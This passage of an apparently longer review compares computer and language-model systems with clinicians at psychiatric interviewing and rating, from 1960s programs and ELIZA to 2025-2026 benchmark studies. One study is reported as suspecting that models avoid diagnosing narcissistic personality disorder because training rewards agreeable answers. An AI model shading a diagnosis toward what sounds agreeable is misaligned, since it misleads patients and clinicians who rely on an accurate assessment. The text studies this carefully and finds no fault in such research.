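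If a machine agreed with each of two experts more than the experts agreed with each other, this would be some evidence that it was more accurate than either, because it could hardly match the random errors of both. But it might have learned mistakes that the experts share.

There are three main ways round the problem, and each has a weakness. One is to use a panel of experts who have information a single interviewer lacks, such as old records, relatives' accounts and months of follow-up. If three experts are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority will be right about 90% of the time (0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896). Researchers can then compare both the machine and a single expert with the panel. In practice the gain is smaller, because experts who trained together make some of the same mistakes.

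Another way to check an assessment is to wait and see what happens. *Prediction of suicide attempts using clinician assessment, patient self-report, and electronic health records* reports on 1,220 patients, 268 of whom attempted suicide within six months. Accuracy here means the chance that a randomly chosen patient who later made an attempt had a higher predicted risk than one who did not, so a coin toss would score 0.5. Models that used only clinicians' assessments scored 0.60, and models that used patients' own answers to questions scored 0.77. Even a comparison this clear is imperfect, because treatment can change the outcome. If a clinician recognises that a patient is suicidal, admits him to hospital and prevents an attempt, the correct warning looks like a false alarm. It is also hard to say what later event would confirm a formulation such as the nurse's wish to be cared for.

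Researchers can also write a patient's problems in advance and have an actor play the patient, so they know exactly what an interviewer should find. But an invented patient has only the problems the researchers thought of, and may describe them more clearly than a frightened or confused person would.

### The first computer interviewers

In 1965, Warner Slack and his colleagues at the University of Wisconsin began using the LINC, a small laboratory computer, to interview patients. *A Computer-Based Medical-History System* (Slack, Hicks and colleagues, 1966) describes a program that asked about allergies. A question appeared on a screen, the patient pressed one of four keys, and the answer determined what came next. In a study of 50 patients, the computer's histories of past allergies were better than those the doctors had recorded, though the doctors may have left out things that patients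 had told them. The computer obtained less detail about current asthma. It could ask only prewritten questions, whereas a doctor could pursue whatever the patient brought up.

Most of the patients liked the computer interview, but their answers were mixed when Slack's group asked them to compare the computer with their doctors. Some said both that they preferred the computer and that they preferred the doctor. In *Patient-Computer Dialogue*, Slack attributed this to their not wanting to hurt anyone's feelings.

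John Greist, a psychiatrist at the same university, noticed that he forgot to ask patients important questions and that his wording affected their answers, according to Psychiatric Times' *Physician Fills Niche With Self-Administered Psychotherapy Programs*. A computer asks every question on its list, always in the same words. In 1973 Greist and his colleagues reported a program that interviewed 22 suicidal patients and predicted whether each would make an attempt. The patients preferred it to talking to a doctor.

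The prediction used Bayes's theorem, with probabilities that came partly from people's estimates. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one patient in ten makes an attempt, so the odds are 1 to 9. If people who make an attempt are three times as likely as others to have a detailed plan, the odds for a patient who reports having one are 3 to 9. If they are also twice as likely to live alone, the odds for a patient who reports both are 6 to 9, a probability of 40%. Multiplying like this assumes that the answers are independent within each group, which is seldom quite true. The program did the arithmetic consistently, but it depended on human judgement about how much each answer should count.

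The results favoured the computer, though the numbers of patients were very small. In a retrospective comparison, the program identified more of the patients who had attempted suicide than experienced clinicians did, but was slightly worse at identifying those who had not. *A probabilistic system for identifying suicide attempters* (Gray, 2013), a summary on an investment firm's website, reports that in a later comparison of 30 patients, the computer identified 75% of the attempters and the clinicians 22%. Time's *A computer may know* reports another comparison, of 72 cases, in which the computer correctly identified three patients. Even a system that misses half of such patients would find three out of three one time in eight.

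Levine, Ancil and Roberts reported a somewhat larger study in *Assessment of Suicide Risk by Computer-Delivered Self-Rating Questionnaire*. A computer and then a psychiatrist interviewed 102 patients who had been in hospital after harming themselves. The study found that the computer predicted suicidality better, and that a patient's personality affected how ill the psychiatrist thought they were. But the computer always went first, so the patients may have been tired or less forthcoming by the time they saw the psychiatrist.

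*Clinical Computer Applications in Mental Health* (Greist, Klein and colleagues, 1983) reviewed the work of this kind done by then. It concluded that most patients gave a computer information at least as reliable as they gave clinicians, and far more complete. The exceptions were some people with severe brain disorders, florid mania or antisocial personality disorder. Greist and colleagues were developing such programs and were keen for clinicians to adopt them. Still, one would expect a computer to do best on completeness, because it doesn't leave out questions by mistake or run out of time.

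### Do people tell a computer more?

The studies that Slack reviewed suggested that people were more open with a computer about embarrassing things. Patients with alcoholism found it easier to report heavy drinking to a computer than to a psychiatrist. In other studies, patients were more likely to tell a computer about impotence, being fired or attempting suicide.

Turner and colleagues (1998) ran a much larger experiment, randomly assigning 1,690 American males aged 15 to 19 to answer questions on paper or on a computer that also read the questions aloud through headphones. On paper, 1.5% reported sexual contact with another male, compared with 5.5% on the computer. Reports of injecting drugs were also at least three times as common on the computer. Because assignment was random, the two groups are unlikely to have differed this much in their actual behavior. But the experiment compared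 the computer with paper, not with a human interviewer, and hearing the questions may have helped poor readers. Turner and colleagues also had to assume that more reports meant more honest ones.

Lucas and colleagues (2014) isolated the effect of believing that an interviewer is a computer. All participants talked to the same animated interviewer on a screen, but some believed that a computer controlled it and others that a person did. Those who believed it was a computer were less afraid of disclosing things and showed sadness more intensely, and observers rated them as more willing to disclose. Fear of being judged by the listener probably explains at least part of the difference. A skilled therapist can also reduce that fear, but the experiment didn't include one.

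Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, show that the effect is less general than these two experiments suggest. Richman and colleagues (1999) pooled 61 studies and found almost no overall difference between computers and paper in how much people tried to make themselves look good. People did this less on computers when they were alone and could go back to change their answers. Dodou and de Winter (2014) also found practically no difference across 51 studies. Gnambs and Kaspar (2015) looked instead at reports of specific behaviours, such as drug use, and found that people admitted to more on a computer, especially when the behaviour was very sensitive.

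These results are compatible, since people may describe their character the same way on a screen and on paper but feel safer admitting to a crime on a screen. I would not expect a screen to change answers much for most MINI questions, such as those about sleep and appetite. Most of the comparisons above are with paper, so we can learn little from them about how a computer would do against an expert interviewer.

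### Formulas against clinicians

Once somebody has gathered and rated the information, a person or a formula can combine it. The formula can be as simple as a list of points, such as two for a previous suicide attempt and one for living alone. The psychologist Paul Meehl compared the two methods in a 1954 book. He found about twenty studies, on topics such as success in training, reoffending and recovery from mental illness. In all but one, the formula did about as well as the clinicians or better.

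Grove and colleagues (2000) pooled 136 such studies from medicine and psychology. Formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. They were clearly better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, while clinicians were clearly better in 6% to 16%. The rest were roughly ties. Clinicians rarely won, but Greist and colleagues overstated the case in 1983 when they wrote that mathematical predictions "virtually always surpassed" clinical ones. More experience didn't help clinicians much. They did worse relative to the formulas when they had information from an interview, perhaps because a vivid conversation led them to overweight some details.

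Consistency explains part of the formulas' advantage. In 1970 the psychologist Lewis Goldberg fitted a formula to each of 29 clinicians' own judgements of personality tests. Most of the formulas were slightly more accurate than the clinicians they imitated. Each formula gave the test scores roughly the same weights as its clinician did, but applied them the same way every time.

Robert Holt, another psychologist, objected that many of these contests were unfair. Clinicians often had to work from a file, without meeting the person, and predict things they didn't normally predict, such as college grades, while researchers had fitted the formula's weights to earlier cases with known outcomes. The objection is reasonable for some of the studies, but it doesn't easily explain why interview information didn't help the clinicians.

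Meehl himself pointed out that a formula can miss a decisive fact. It might predict that a man will go to the cinema on Friday, because he nearly always does, but anyone who knows he has just broken his leg should overrule it. Clinicians sometimes learn such facts, but they lose accuracy if they overrule the formula whenever a patient seems unusual, because most patients seem unusual in some way.

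Formulas also predict rare events poorly. *Prediction of suicide in psychiatric patients* (1983) followed 4,800 patients admitted to a veterans' hospital. Many measurements were related to later suicide, but every attempt to identify which patients were at risk failed. One scoring system based on these patients flagged 35 of 63 suicides, but it also flagged 1,206 people who did not kill themselves, so fewer than 3% of its warnings were correct.

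The biggest limitation in comparing machines with expert interviewers is that people had usually gathered the data. *Routine Diagnosis by Computer* describes a University of Missouri system that gave clinicians probabilities for different diagnoses, using information from clerks, technicians, relatives and hospital staff. Johnson, Williams and colleagues built a system that assessed new patients and made decisions that compared well with those of experienced clinicians, but staff entered part of the data too. If a nurse has noted that a patient "seems suspicious of his family", the nurse has done the hard part, and the formula only has to weight that observation.

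### ELIZA and the argument about computer therapists

In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, published ELIZA, a program that let people type whatever they liked. It looked for keywords and turned the user's own words into a reply. If someone typed that they were unhappy, it might ask whether coming here would help them not to be unhappy. When it found no keyword, it wrote something like "Please go on". This resembled the style of Carl Rogers, whose therapy relied heavily on reflecting back what the client had said. ELIZA did not process the meaning of the words, and nobody tested it as a treatment. People liked it all the same, and Frances recalls in *Will Computers Replace Psychotherapists?* that they found it remarkably empathic and attributed human feelings to it, which horrified Weizenbaum.

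*A computer method of psychotherapy* (Colby, Watt and Gilbert, 1966) proposed that a computer system could treat several hundred patients an hour. Human therapists would help design and run it, and would no longer have to see patients one at a time. Kenneth Colby, a psychiatrist, later wrote PARRY, which imitated a patient with paranoia, and Overcoming Depression, a program for people with depression, according to 99% Invisible's *The ELIZA Effect*.

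Weizenbaum thought that nobody should build a computer therapist. He saw no limit, in principle, to how intelligent a computer could become. But he thought its intelligence would always be alien in certain human matters, because it would learn about the world through different experiences from a person's. His main objection was moral. In *A Response to John McCarthy* (1976), he compared computer therapy to lobotomy, which also "cures" some disorders. He feared that patients would come to see themselves as mere objects, and he doubted that a treatment that did this should be called a cure.

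John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, disagreed on both points in *Reply to Weizenbaum's Reply and Challenge to a Debate* (1976). He pointed out that deaf and blind people, meaning those who are both, have very different experiences from others, yet develop surprisingly similar views of the world. He thought work on a computer therapist was premature until researchers understood the mind better, and he knew of no program that he would support. But he asked why building one would be immoral if its developers tested its benefits and side effects as carefully as those of any other medical treatment.

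McCarthy's kind of test can show whether patients get better. It could also detect some of the harm that Weizenbaum feared, if researchers asked patients afterwards how they saw themselves, but it couldn't settle how computer therapy would affect a whole culture's idea of a person. In an early trial published in 1990, Greist's colleague Paulette Selmi and others randomly assigned 36 people with depression to a computer program, a human therapist or a waiting list. The program taught patients to examine and change their thoughts and habits, and it reduced their depression about as much as the therapist did. But each group had only a dozen people, so the trial could easily have missed a real difference between the program and the therapist.

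## Can AI systems judge a recorded interview as well as clinicians?

The best language models judge interview transcripts about as well as early-career clinicians. In a few small studies they came close to experienced clinicians, but none shows convincingly that a model is better than senior experts. In all these studies somebody else had already asked the questions, so the models only had to rate, diagnose or interpret the answers.

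### The Mannheim study

*Benchmarking large language models against practicing clinicians on psychopathological assessment* (Lenz, Naamanka and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed comparison. Psychiatrists held three interviews of about half an hour each with a performer trained to simulate patients, who improvised a patient with depression, then one with mania and one with schizophrenia. Raters then marked each of the 100 symptoms in the AMDP system, a checklist widely used in German-speaking psychiatry, as absent, present or not assessable.

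The reference standard came from three senior psychiatrists who help write and teach the AMDP manual. They watched each video separately and then discussed it until they agreed on every symptom, which took about three hours per video.

The 108 clinicians came from three German hospitals. Most were doctors still training as psychiatrists, and half had worked in psychiatry for three years or less. They watched the videos and had 15 minutes afterwards to finish their ratings. Ten language models received only the transcripts, with no description of how the patient looked or moved.

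GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview did best, each rating 72% of the symptoms correctly. Lenz and colleagues chose GPT-5.1 for the main comparison.

| Interview | Average clinician | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.1's percentile among the clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depression | 0.79 | 0.81 | 54th |
| Mania | 0.68 | 0.76 | 93rd |
| Schizophrenia | 0.58 | 0.60 | 62nd |
| All three | 0.68 | 0.72 | 64th |

None of GPT-5.1's leads in the separate interviews was statistically significant after Lenz and colleagues corrected for making three comparisons. The clinicians' accuracies also varied widely, from 0.36 to 0.89.

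The figures for GPT-5.1 are probably slightly too high, because Lenz and colleagues picked the best model using the same three interviews they used to report its score. The average for all ten models was only 0.61, and DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.49. But the models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better. The study had one performer and one interview per disorder, so it can't establish that models are especially good at recognising mania.

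### Video against text

A transcript records a patient's words but not her behavior, such as staring at the floor for ten seconds before saying she was fine. Ratings of nine of the 100 symptoms, including restlessness and blunted affect (showing little emotion), depend mainly on observing such behavior. Across the three interviews, GPT-5.1 marked 17 of the 27 ratings for these symptoms "not assessable". It got none of the nine right in the schizophrenia interview, and excluding them would have raised its accuracy in that interview from 0.60 to 0.66.

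"Not assessable" was often a fair answer based on the transcript, but it counted as a mistake because the experts had seen the video. The study therefore compares a practical way of using a language model with the way clinicians normally work. It doesn't establish whether the model or clinicians would interpret the same information better.

GPT-5.1 also answered "not assessable" more often than clinicians did on the other 91 symptoms, so the missing video can't be the whole explanation. The next table sorts the errors in all 300 ratings. For the clinicians, it uses the most common answer to each item.

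| Type of error | GPT-5.1 | Clinicians' most common answer |
|---|---|---|
| Answered "not assessable" when the experts could decide | 37 | 5 |
| Decided when the experts found too little information | 33 | 44 |
| Confused "present" and "absent" | 14 | 20 |
| Total | 84 | 69 |

Lenz and colleagues conclude that clinicians tend to infer too much from incomplete information, while GPT-5.1 applies a stricter standard of evidence. That is broadly right, but GPT-5.1 sometimes guessed too, making 33 decisions for which the experts saw no basis.

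The clinicians did better collectively than GPT-5.1, even though it beat most of them individually. Their most common answers were right 77% of the time, against 72% for GPT-5.1. Pooling the answers of about 40 to 50 people per video removes many individual mistakes. GPT-5.1's answers were also a majority vote, over three runs, but runs of the same model probably share most of their mistakes.

### A simulated supervisor

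Since people and models make different mistakes, a model might help settle disagreements between clinicians. Lenz and colleagues simulated this by forming 2,091 pairs of clinicians who had rated the same video. The paired clinicians disagreed on 35.5% of the ratings. Lenz and colleagues tried three ways to settle each disagreement: choosing one of the two answers at random, taking the answer of a board-certified clinician (one who has completed specialist training), or taking GPT-5.1's answer.

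| Interview | Random choice | Board-certified clinician | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depression | 0.42 | 0.63 | 0.69 |
| Mania | 0.46 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| Schizophrenia | 0.41 | 0.59 | 0.52 |

Random guessing would be right at most half the time, because two different answers can't both be correct. GPT-5.1 did much better than chance and, overall, about as well as the specialists. But there were only eight or nine specialists for two of the videos and three for the schizophrenia video.

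No clinician saw GPT-5.1's answers. In a hospital, someone would have to decide when to accept them, and research on human-AI teams suggests that people often make this decision badly. The simulation also did not correct any case in which both clinicians agreed on a wrong answer.

### Diagnosing personality disorders from life stories

*Patterns vs. Patients* (Drożdż, Dudzic and colleagues, 2025) tested much more experienced people. Three psychiatrists and three psychotherapists, with an average of 18.5 years' experience, read transcripts of seven Polish speakers telling their life stories. Three of the speakers had borderline personality disorder, which involves unstable emotions, relationships and sense of self. Three had narcissistic personality disorder, which involves inflated but fragile self-importance, and one was healthy. Four other clinicians had confirmed each patient's diagnosis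 beforehand. Sixteen language models read the same transcripts three times each.

Every person and AI model named a diagnosis, without a list to choose from, and rated its severity from 0 to 3. The overall score averages the percentages correct on the two tasks. Google's two Gemini Pro models scored 65.48% and the professionals 43.57%, a gap of about one and a half answers out of seven.

Yet the models were far worse at detecting narcissistic personality disorder. Drożdż and colleagues measured detection with the F1 score, which combines precision, P (the share of a group's positive diagnoses that are correct), and recall, R (the share of true cases that it finds):

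F1 = 2PR/(P + R).

Neither group diagnosed narcissistic personality disorder in anyone who didn't have it, so precision (P) was 1 for both. The professionals found a third of the cases, which gives an F1 score of 2 × 0.333/1.333 = 0.50. The models found 3.5%, which gives about 0.07.

Both results can hold because they describe different sets of models. The 65.48% is for the two Gemini models, while the 0.07 covers all sixteen. The Gemini models recognised narcissistic personality disorder in 5 of their 18 readings of those patients (28%), not far below the professionals' 33%. The other fourteen models never recognised it.

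The overall score also depends on more than recognising narcissism. A model that recognised the three borderline patients and the healthy person would get four of the seven diagnoses right (57%) without finding a single narcissistic patient. Twelve of the sixteen models got exactly 57%. The models found nearly all the borderline patients partly because they diagnosed borderline so readily, and 27% of those diagnoses were wrong. They also rated the severity of the narcissistic patients' problems correctly more often than the professionals did (41% against 22%), although they misdiagnosed the patients.

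Drożdż and colleagues suspect that models avoid the word "narcissistic" because their training rewards agreeable answers and the word is an insult in everyday speech. The better severity ratings fit this explanation, but nobody tested it. One way to test it would be to give the models a neutral name for the same disorder.

Seven cases are very few, and the professionals' low score may reflect the task more than their skill. They normally diagnose people they can see and question. Here they barely agreed with each other (kappa was 0.11), and some complained of too little information. They marked 19% of their diagnoses as guesses, while the models marked none.

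### Psychoanalytic material

Psychoanalytic interviews ought to be harder to judge, because they require more inference. AutoPsyC, a program built by Hossain and colleagues, rates four inner conflicts from OPD interviews. It first summarises the interview. Four copies of a small language model, each trained on a different quarter of the interviews, then rate each conflict using the summary, examples, and passages from the transcript and the OPD manual. A weighted vote combines their ratings.

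On 141 interviews, AutoPsyC's F1 scores, averaged over the five possible ratings, were 0.81 for dominance or submissiveness, 0.78 for dependency on others, 0.59 for self-sufficiency and 0.58 for self-esteem. Random guessing scored between 0.20 and 0.33. Hossain and colleagues compared AutoPsyC with simple baselines and with versions of itself that lacked some parts, but not with analysts. Unless a second analyst rates the same interviews, nobody can tell whether 0.58 is poor or about as good as an analyst would score. The study left out Oedipal conflicts because 120 of the 141 people showed none.

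In *Large Language Models for Psychiatric Interview Analysis*, Lodrant, Melinščak and colleagues tested how well GPT-4o could score the STIPO-R, the revised version of the interview based on Kernberg's theory. They used only the questions about identity, from interviews with 25 adolescents, 16 of them patients. Given the official scoring rules, GPT-4o gave the same score as the clinicians on 66% of items. Its total scores correlated with theirs at 0.90, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship.

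This result is weaker than it sounds. If GPT-4o had scored every adolescent five points too high, the correlation would have been the same. Lodrant and colleagues also chose the 25 adolescents to cover the whole range from healthy to severely disturbed, which makes a high correlation easier to reach. When GPT-4o rated only how positive or negative the adolescents' answers sounded, the strength of the correlation with the clinicians' scores was still 0.82, so much of the agreement may come from noticing how unhappy somebody sounds.

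Antichi, Sajno and colleagues (2026), in *Using LLMs as a clinician support for detecting defense mechanisms from psychotherapy transcripts*, report much weaker agreement. They studied the first two sessions of a 1982 psychoanalysis of a woman with agoraphobia. Two clinicians coded each session using a simplified list of 12 defences, such as denial, projection and humour. All the clinicians had at least five years' experience, but none was certified in the coding system. ChatGPT and Gemini coded the same sessions using the same definitions.

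Antichi and colleagues measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when two raters give identical numbers and near 0 when their numbers are unrelated. The correlation between the clinicians was 0.72 in the first session and 0.95 in the second. The correlation between ChatGPT and Gemini was 0.40 and 0.05, so the models could hardly have been applying the definitions in the same way. Even the clinicians' figures may overstate their agreement, because they are based only on how often each defence was counted in a whole session, and two raters who each counted four projections could be counting different remarks.

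Together, the models proposed 49 defences that were missing from the clinicians' agreed lists. After discussion with a supervisor, the clinicians accepted that they had overlooked 21 of these and rejected the other 28. Suggestions that are wrong more than half the time can still be useful if they are quick to check, and the models needed only about 15 minutes of an operator's time, compared with three and a half hours for a clinician.

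Models have come closer to experts in open-ended interpretation. Moskalewicz, Sterna and colleagues (2026), in *Computational Phenomenology of Borderline Personality Disorder*, had three models identify themes in the life stories of 24 hospital patients. Claude reproduced seven of the 12 themes that researchers had earlier found in the same interviews, Gemini five and GPT-4o none. Four experts rated each analysis out of 5, and the averages were 4.56 for the human analysis, 4.21 for Gemini, 3.68 for Claude and 2.65 for GPT-4o. The difference between the human analysis and Gemini's wasn't statistically significant. However, two of the four experts had written the human analysis, and it was three times as long as Gemini's. Both facts may have raised its rating.

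### Symptom ratings for real patients

Larger studies with real patients mostly measure how closely a model reproduces one clinician's or researcher's ratings. Zhu, Tashevski and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for assessment of psychosis risk*, tested 11 freely downloadable models on the first half hour of interviews with 373 people. In 80% of cases, the best model correctly judged whether the person was at high risk of psychosis. Calling everyone high-risk would have been right about 63% of the time. The model caught 93% of the high-risk cases but also flagged 42% of the others. In about half of the 15 worst errors, which Zhu and colleagues examined, the models had counted unusual but normal experiences, such as mistrust after being badly treated, as symptoms.

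Chen, Horga and Escola (2026), in *Using Large Language Models to Measure Symptom Severity Scores*, had OpenAI's o3-mini score 24 symptoms in high-risk patients. On interviews about psychotic symptoms, its total scores had an intraclass correlation of 0.73 with trained raters' scores. Chen and colleagues compare this with 0.70 between human raters in a 1993 study, but their 0.73 is the reliability of an average of two sets of ratings. The equivalent for single ratings is about 0.57, and the 1993 study didn't specify which version it used. On open conversations, the correlation fell from 0.73 to 0.42 because patients often didn't mention their symptoms unless asked. For patients with an earlier score on record, repeating that score was more accurate than having o3-mini read only the new transcript.

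The closest match with specialists comes from a Korean study, *Large Language Models for Distress Rating in Korean Psycho-Oncology Interviews* (Kim, Son and colleagues, 2026). Psychiatrists who specialise in cancer care interviewed 101 patients and rated 39 symptoms and difficulties during the interviews. Three models then rated the transcripts, with intraclass correlations of 0.82 to 0.87 against the psychiatrists. A second psychiatrist re-rated 30 of the cases and reached 0.91. The models had some help from the first psychiatrist's time stamps, which marked the part of the conversation that concerned each symptom. Their most common clear mistake was misjudging how severe a symptom had to be to count.

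### Different models, different patients

The strongest reason for caution about all these results is an October 2026 preprint, *Language-Model Ratings of Depression Reflect the Rater More Than the Patient*. Lin (2026) applied 880 automated raters to the same 189 interviews. Each rater combined one of 11 models with a different set of instruction wording, answer format and a few other settings. The standard was a questionnaire in which patients reported their own symptoms, and a score of 10 or more out of 24 counted as positive.

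The choice of model accounted for 30.0% of the variation in scores, while stable differences between the patients accounted for only 10.5%. Many of the raters nevertheless ranked patients quite well, usually giving a patient with a positive questionnaire a higher score than one without. The problem was the threshold they used for flagging a patient. Lin describes two models that ranked patients almost equally well. Out of 100 people, 30 of whom had a positive questionnaire, one model would flag 24 and miss 14 of the 30, while the other would flag 80 and miss one.

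Trivial changes to the answer format also affected the results. Lin had some raters answer with letters, from A for "not at all" to D for "nearly every day". Reversing the letters typically changed the share of flagged patients by 21 percentage points, though the interviews and questions were the same.

Part of this is easy to fix. Lin used questionnaires from 40 patients to reset each rater's threshold, and accuracy on the remaining patients rose from 61% to 75%. Two reasonably accurate raters had disagreed on 40% of patients, and after the reset they disagreed on 20%. They still disagreed because they also ranked patients differently, which changing the thresholds can't fix.

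Lin could use only fairly small models, which ran on a local computer and answered without reasoning first, so the best current models may be more consistent. But ChatGPT and Gemini also disagreed badly about defences in the study by Antichi and colleagues. No clinicians rated Lin's interviews, and they might not have done much better. In Mannheim, two clinicians who watched the same video disagreed on more than a third of the symptoms. A hospital can at least keep using the same model with the same instructions, but it would have to test that exact combination, because good results from another model are little evidence that its own will do well.

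### Has any model beaten senior experts?

The studies reach quite different comparators.

| Study | People the models competed with | Level of the best model |
|---|---|---|
| Lenz and colleagues | 108 mostly early-career clinicians | Slightly above the average clinician, below their pooled answers and the expert panel |
| Drożdż and colleagues | Six experienced professionals | Above their average, on seven cases |
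| Kim and colleagues | One additional specialist, on 30 cases | Slightly below |
| Moskalewicz and colleagues | The researchers who wrote the original analysis | Slightly below, but not significantly |
| Antichi and colleagues | Clinicians with at least five years' experience | Poor agreement in one session, moderate in the other |
| Lodrant and colleagues, Hossain and colleagues, Zhu and colleagues, Chen and colleagues | None, since human ratings served only as the standard | Unknown |
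| Lin | None | Unknown |

Only Drożdż and colleagues report models scoring above highly experienced professionals, and they compare the best two of sixteen models with the average professional. The psychotherapists averaged nearly five correct diagnoses out of seven, over two more than the psychiatrists. Gemini 3 Pro, the best model at naming the disorder, averaged five. That is roughly level with the psychotherapists, who made up half of the group of six professionals.

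The Mannheim study can't settle the matter either. The Central Institute of Mental Health acknowledges that too few experienced specialists took part for a reliable comparison. The three most senior psychiatrists in the study wrote the answer key, so no model could have outscored them. To show that a model is better than senior experts, researchers would need to have both rate the same real interviews and score their ratings against a standard that neither had produced, which none of these studies did.

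## Can AI systems conduct the interview better than experts?

In psychiatry, AI systems probably can't interview better than experts yet. In the most extensive direct comparison, experts learned more from simulated patients than any language model did, and they diagnosed the patients much more accurately. The best result for an AI interviewer comes from recruitment. Job applicants who talked to an AI system were more likely to get the job, and to still have it a month later, than applicants who talked to a human recruiter.

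### Experts and models in a simulated hospital

In *MentalHospital*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026) had people and language models carry out complete psychiatric consultations with simulated patients based on 1,193 anonymised hospital records covering 76 disorders. A language model plays each patient and reveals details from the record only when the interviewer reaches the relevant topic. Its replies also describe the patient's behaviour, which gives the interviewer some of the information that a transcript leaves out.

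The interviewer questions the patient, requests examinations, writes a clinical note, makes a diagnosis and proposes treatment. Five psychiatrists, three psychologists, 14 trainees and 12 language models did this, though Yang and colleagues list results for only 11 of the models. The table shows percentages for the people and for the two models with the highest averages, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Baichuan-M2, a model built for medicine.

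| Measure | Experts | Trainees | GPT-5.5 | Baichuan-M2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information in the record that the interview brought out | 82 | 78 | 69 | 51 |
| Examinations in the record that the interviewer requested | 92 | 71 | 23 | 25 |
| Information in the record that reached the clinical note | 89 | 83 | 45 | 51 |
| Identifying the category of disorder | 91 | 81 | 70 | 81 |
| Ranking the specific diagnoses | 83 | 73 | 50 | 43 |
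| Average | 87 | 77 | 52 | 50 |

The experts led GPT-5.5 by about 36 points and Baichuan-M2 by 37. Yang and colleagues give the 37-point gap as the experts' lead over the strongest model, although GPT-5.5 was slightly closer.

The average exaggerates the gap in interviewing, where the experts led GPT-5.5 by only 13 points. The largest gap is in examinations, where the score depends on requesting the same ones as the original hospital. Psychiatrists know which tests hospitals routinely order, but this has little to do with interviewing. Still, even the trainees got more information from the patients than GPT-5.5 did. GPT-5.5 brought out 85% of the recorded information about the patient's main complaint, but only 56% of the information about mental status, such as mood, thinking and perception.

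The models did better than the experts on some ratings of quality, which run from 1 to 5. The best model scored 2.16 for expressed empathy, against 1.22 for the experts, and models also got the top scores for diagnostic rigour and appropriate treatment. The experts scored higher for the professionalism of their interviewing, with 4.25 against 3.72 for the best model.

These ratings deserve some suspicion. QwQ-32B, the model with the highest score for diagnostic rigour, scored only 26% for ranking the diagnoses, while the experts scored 83%, so the rating may mostly reward reasoning that looks thorough. The raters were themselves small language models, trained to imitate clinicians' judgements. Yang and colleagues checked them only on answers written by other models, and only on those where three experts had agreed, so their accuracy on a psychiatrist's short, practical messages is unknown.

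In one case, the model that showed more empathy obtained much less information. A patient said they were always anxious and sometimes heard strange sounds. Qwen3-14B replied that this sounded frightening and exhausting, and asked to hear more. GPT-5.5 immediately asked whether the sounds were like someone whispering in the patient's ear or came from outside. Qwen3-14B scored 4 out of 5 for empathy and obtained 7.5% of the information in the record, while GPT-5.5 scored 1 out of 5 and obtained 90%. The experts' very low average for empathy suggests that they also went straight to their questions, perhaps because they knew that nobody was suffering. With a real patient, a good interviewer would show empathy as well as gather information.

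### Six clinicians and GPT-4o

A much smaller comparison from September 2026 partly favoured the machine. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician-Grounded Quality Assurance for AI-Assisted Psychiatric Intake*, asked clinicians at Johns Hopkins to interview a simulated patient by text for 20 minutes. Of the 21 who agreed, 12 finished. The comparison uses six of their interviews, with two patients. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, interviewed the same two patients five times each and sent about as many messages as the clinicians did on average.

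Each patient came with ten yes/no facts, such as whether they had a job, had children or used cannabis. GPT-4o uncovered 88% of the facts that were true of a patient, compared with 39% for the clinicians.

That is a big difference, but the list is mostly background. An intake interview at Johns Hopkins routinely takes more than an hour, and a clinician with only 20 minutes might sensibly leave the question about children for later. GPT-4o covered more topics and spent less time on each.

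This matters most when a patient hints at suicide. GPT-4o detected the safety concern in nine of its ten interviews, compared with three of six for the clinicians. But GPT-4o obtained useful detail about the concern in only three of those nine interviews, while the clinicians did so in two of their three. The share of all interviews in which both steps succeeded was therefore nearly the same, at 30% for GPT-4o and 33% for the clinicians.

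In one interview, GPT-4o asked about thoughts of self-harm. The patient said they just got tired of everything sometimes but weren't going to do anything, and GPT-4o moved on to concentration. A clinician who got a similar answer pursued the subject for six messages, asking about hopelessness, passive thoughts of death and finally the means of self-harm. Another clinician got a fuller answer by remarking on the patient's numbness than by asking a question, whereas every GPT-4o message contained a question.

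Shi and colleagues also report that GPT-4o drew more conclusions about topics that had never come up, at a rate of 57%, compared with 28% for the clinicians. However, GPT-4o filled in the forms from both groups' transcripts, so some of this guessing may come from the form-filling rather than the interviews. Almost all the guesses were correct, because they were all negative and mostly concerned things where the answer is usually "no".

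### An AI interview against questionnaires

*Generative AI-assisted clinical interviewing of mental health* (Sikström et al., 2025) tested TalkToAlba, an AI interviewer, on 303 people and nine disorders, including depression, obsessive-compulsive disorder and bipolar disorder. TalkToAlba begins with an open conversation and then checks the DSM-5 criteria. It identified eight of the nine disorders better than standard rating scales did, though these scales are easier to outperform than experts.

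Rating scales are questionnaires that people fill in themselves. The one for depression has just nine questions. No clinician interviewed the participants, so the study doesn't show whether TalkToAlba is better or worse than an expert.

The reference standard was also weak, because it consisted of participants' own reports of past diagnoses by clinicians. Suppose a woman had depression three years ago and has recovered. The depression questionnaire asks only about the past two weeks, so her low score is correct but counts as a miss. An interviewer can ask about the past, and she may mention her diagnosis or describe her symptoms in the terms her psychiatrist used, which she can't do on a questionnaire. TalkToAlba is therefore better than a short questionnaire at recovering a diagnosis the person already knows about. Clinicians need an interview to find disorders that nobody has diagnosed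 yet, which is harder.

### Training an interviewer on simulated patients

Most AI interviewers so far are general-purpose language models given instructions. In October 2026, a team led by Google DeepMind published a different approach in *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake* (Schmidgall, Strother and colleagues, 2026). They used reinforcement learning to train one of Google's smaller models, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, on simulated patients.

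A larger model first wrote profiles of roughly 48,000 fictional patients. Each profile includes a life history, a personality, a correct diagnosis and some facts that the patient withholds until the interviewer asks the right question or earns enough trust. Clinicians did not check the profiles individually. Another model plays the patient and, before each reply, updates the patient's mood and openness based on what the interviewer just said. For example, a patient who is asked bluntly about drinking may deny it early on but answer honestly ten minutes later.

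The model in training interviews the same patient several times, and at the end of each interview it submits a list of diagnoses and a plan. A separate model then scores the whole consultation. Leaving out deductions for technical errors and excessive length, the reward is

reward = 3 × clinical score − penalties for serious failures.

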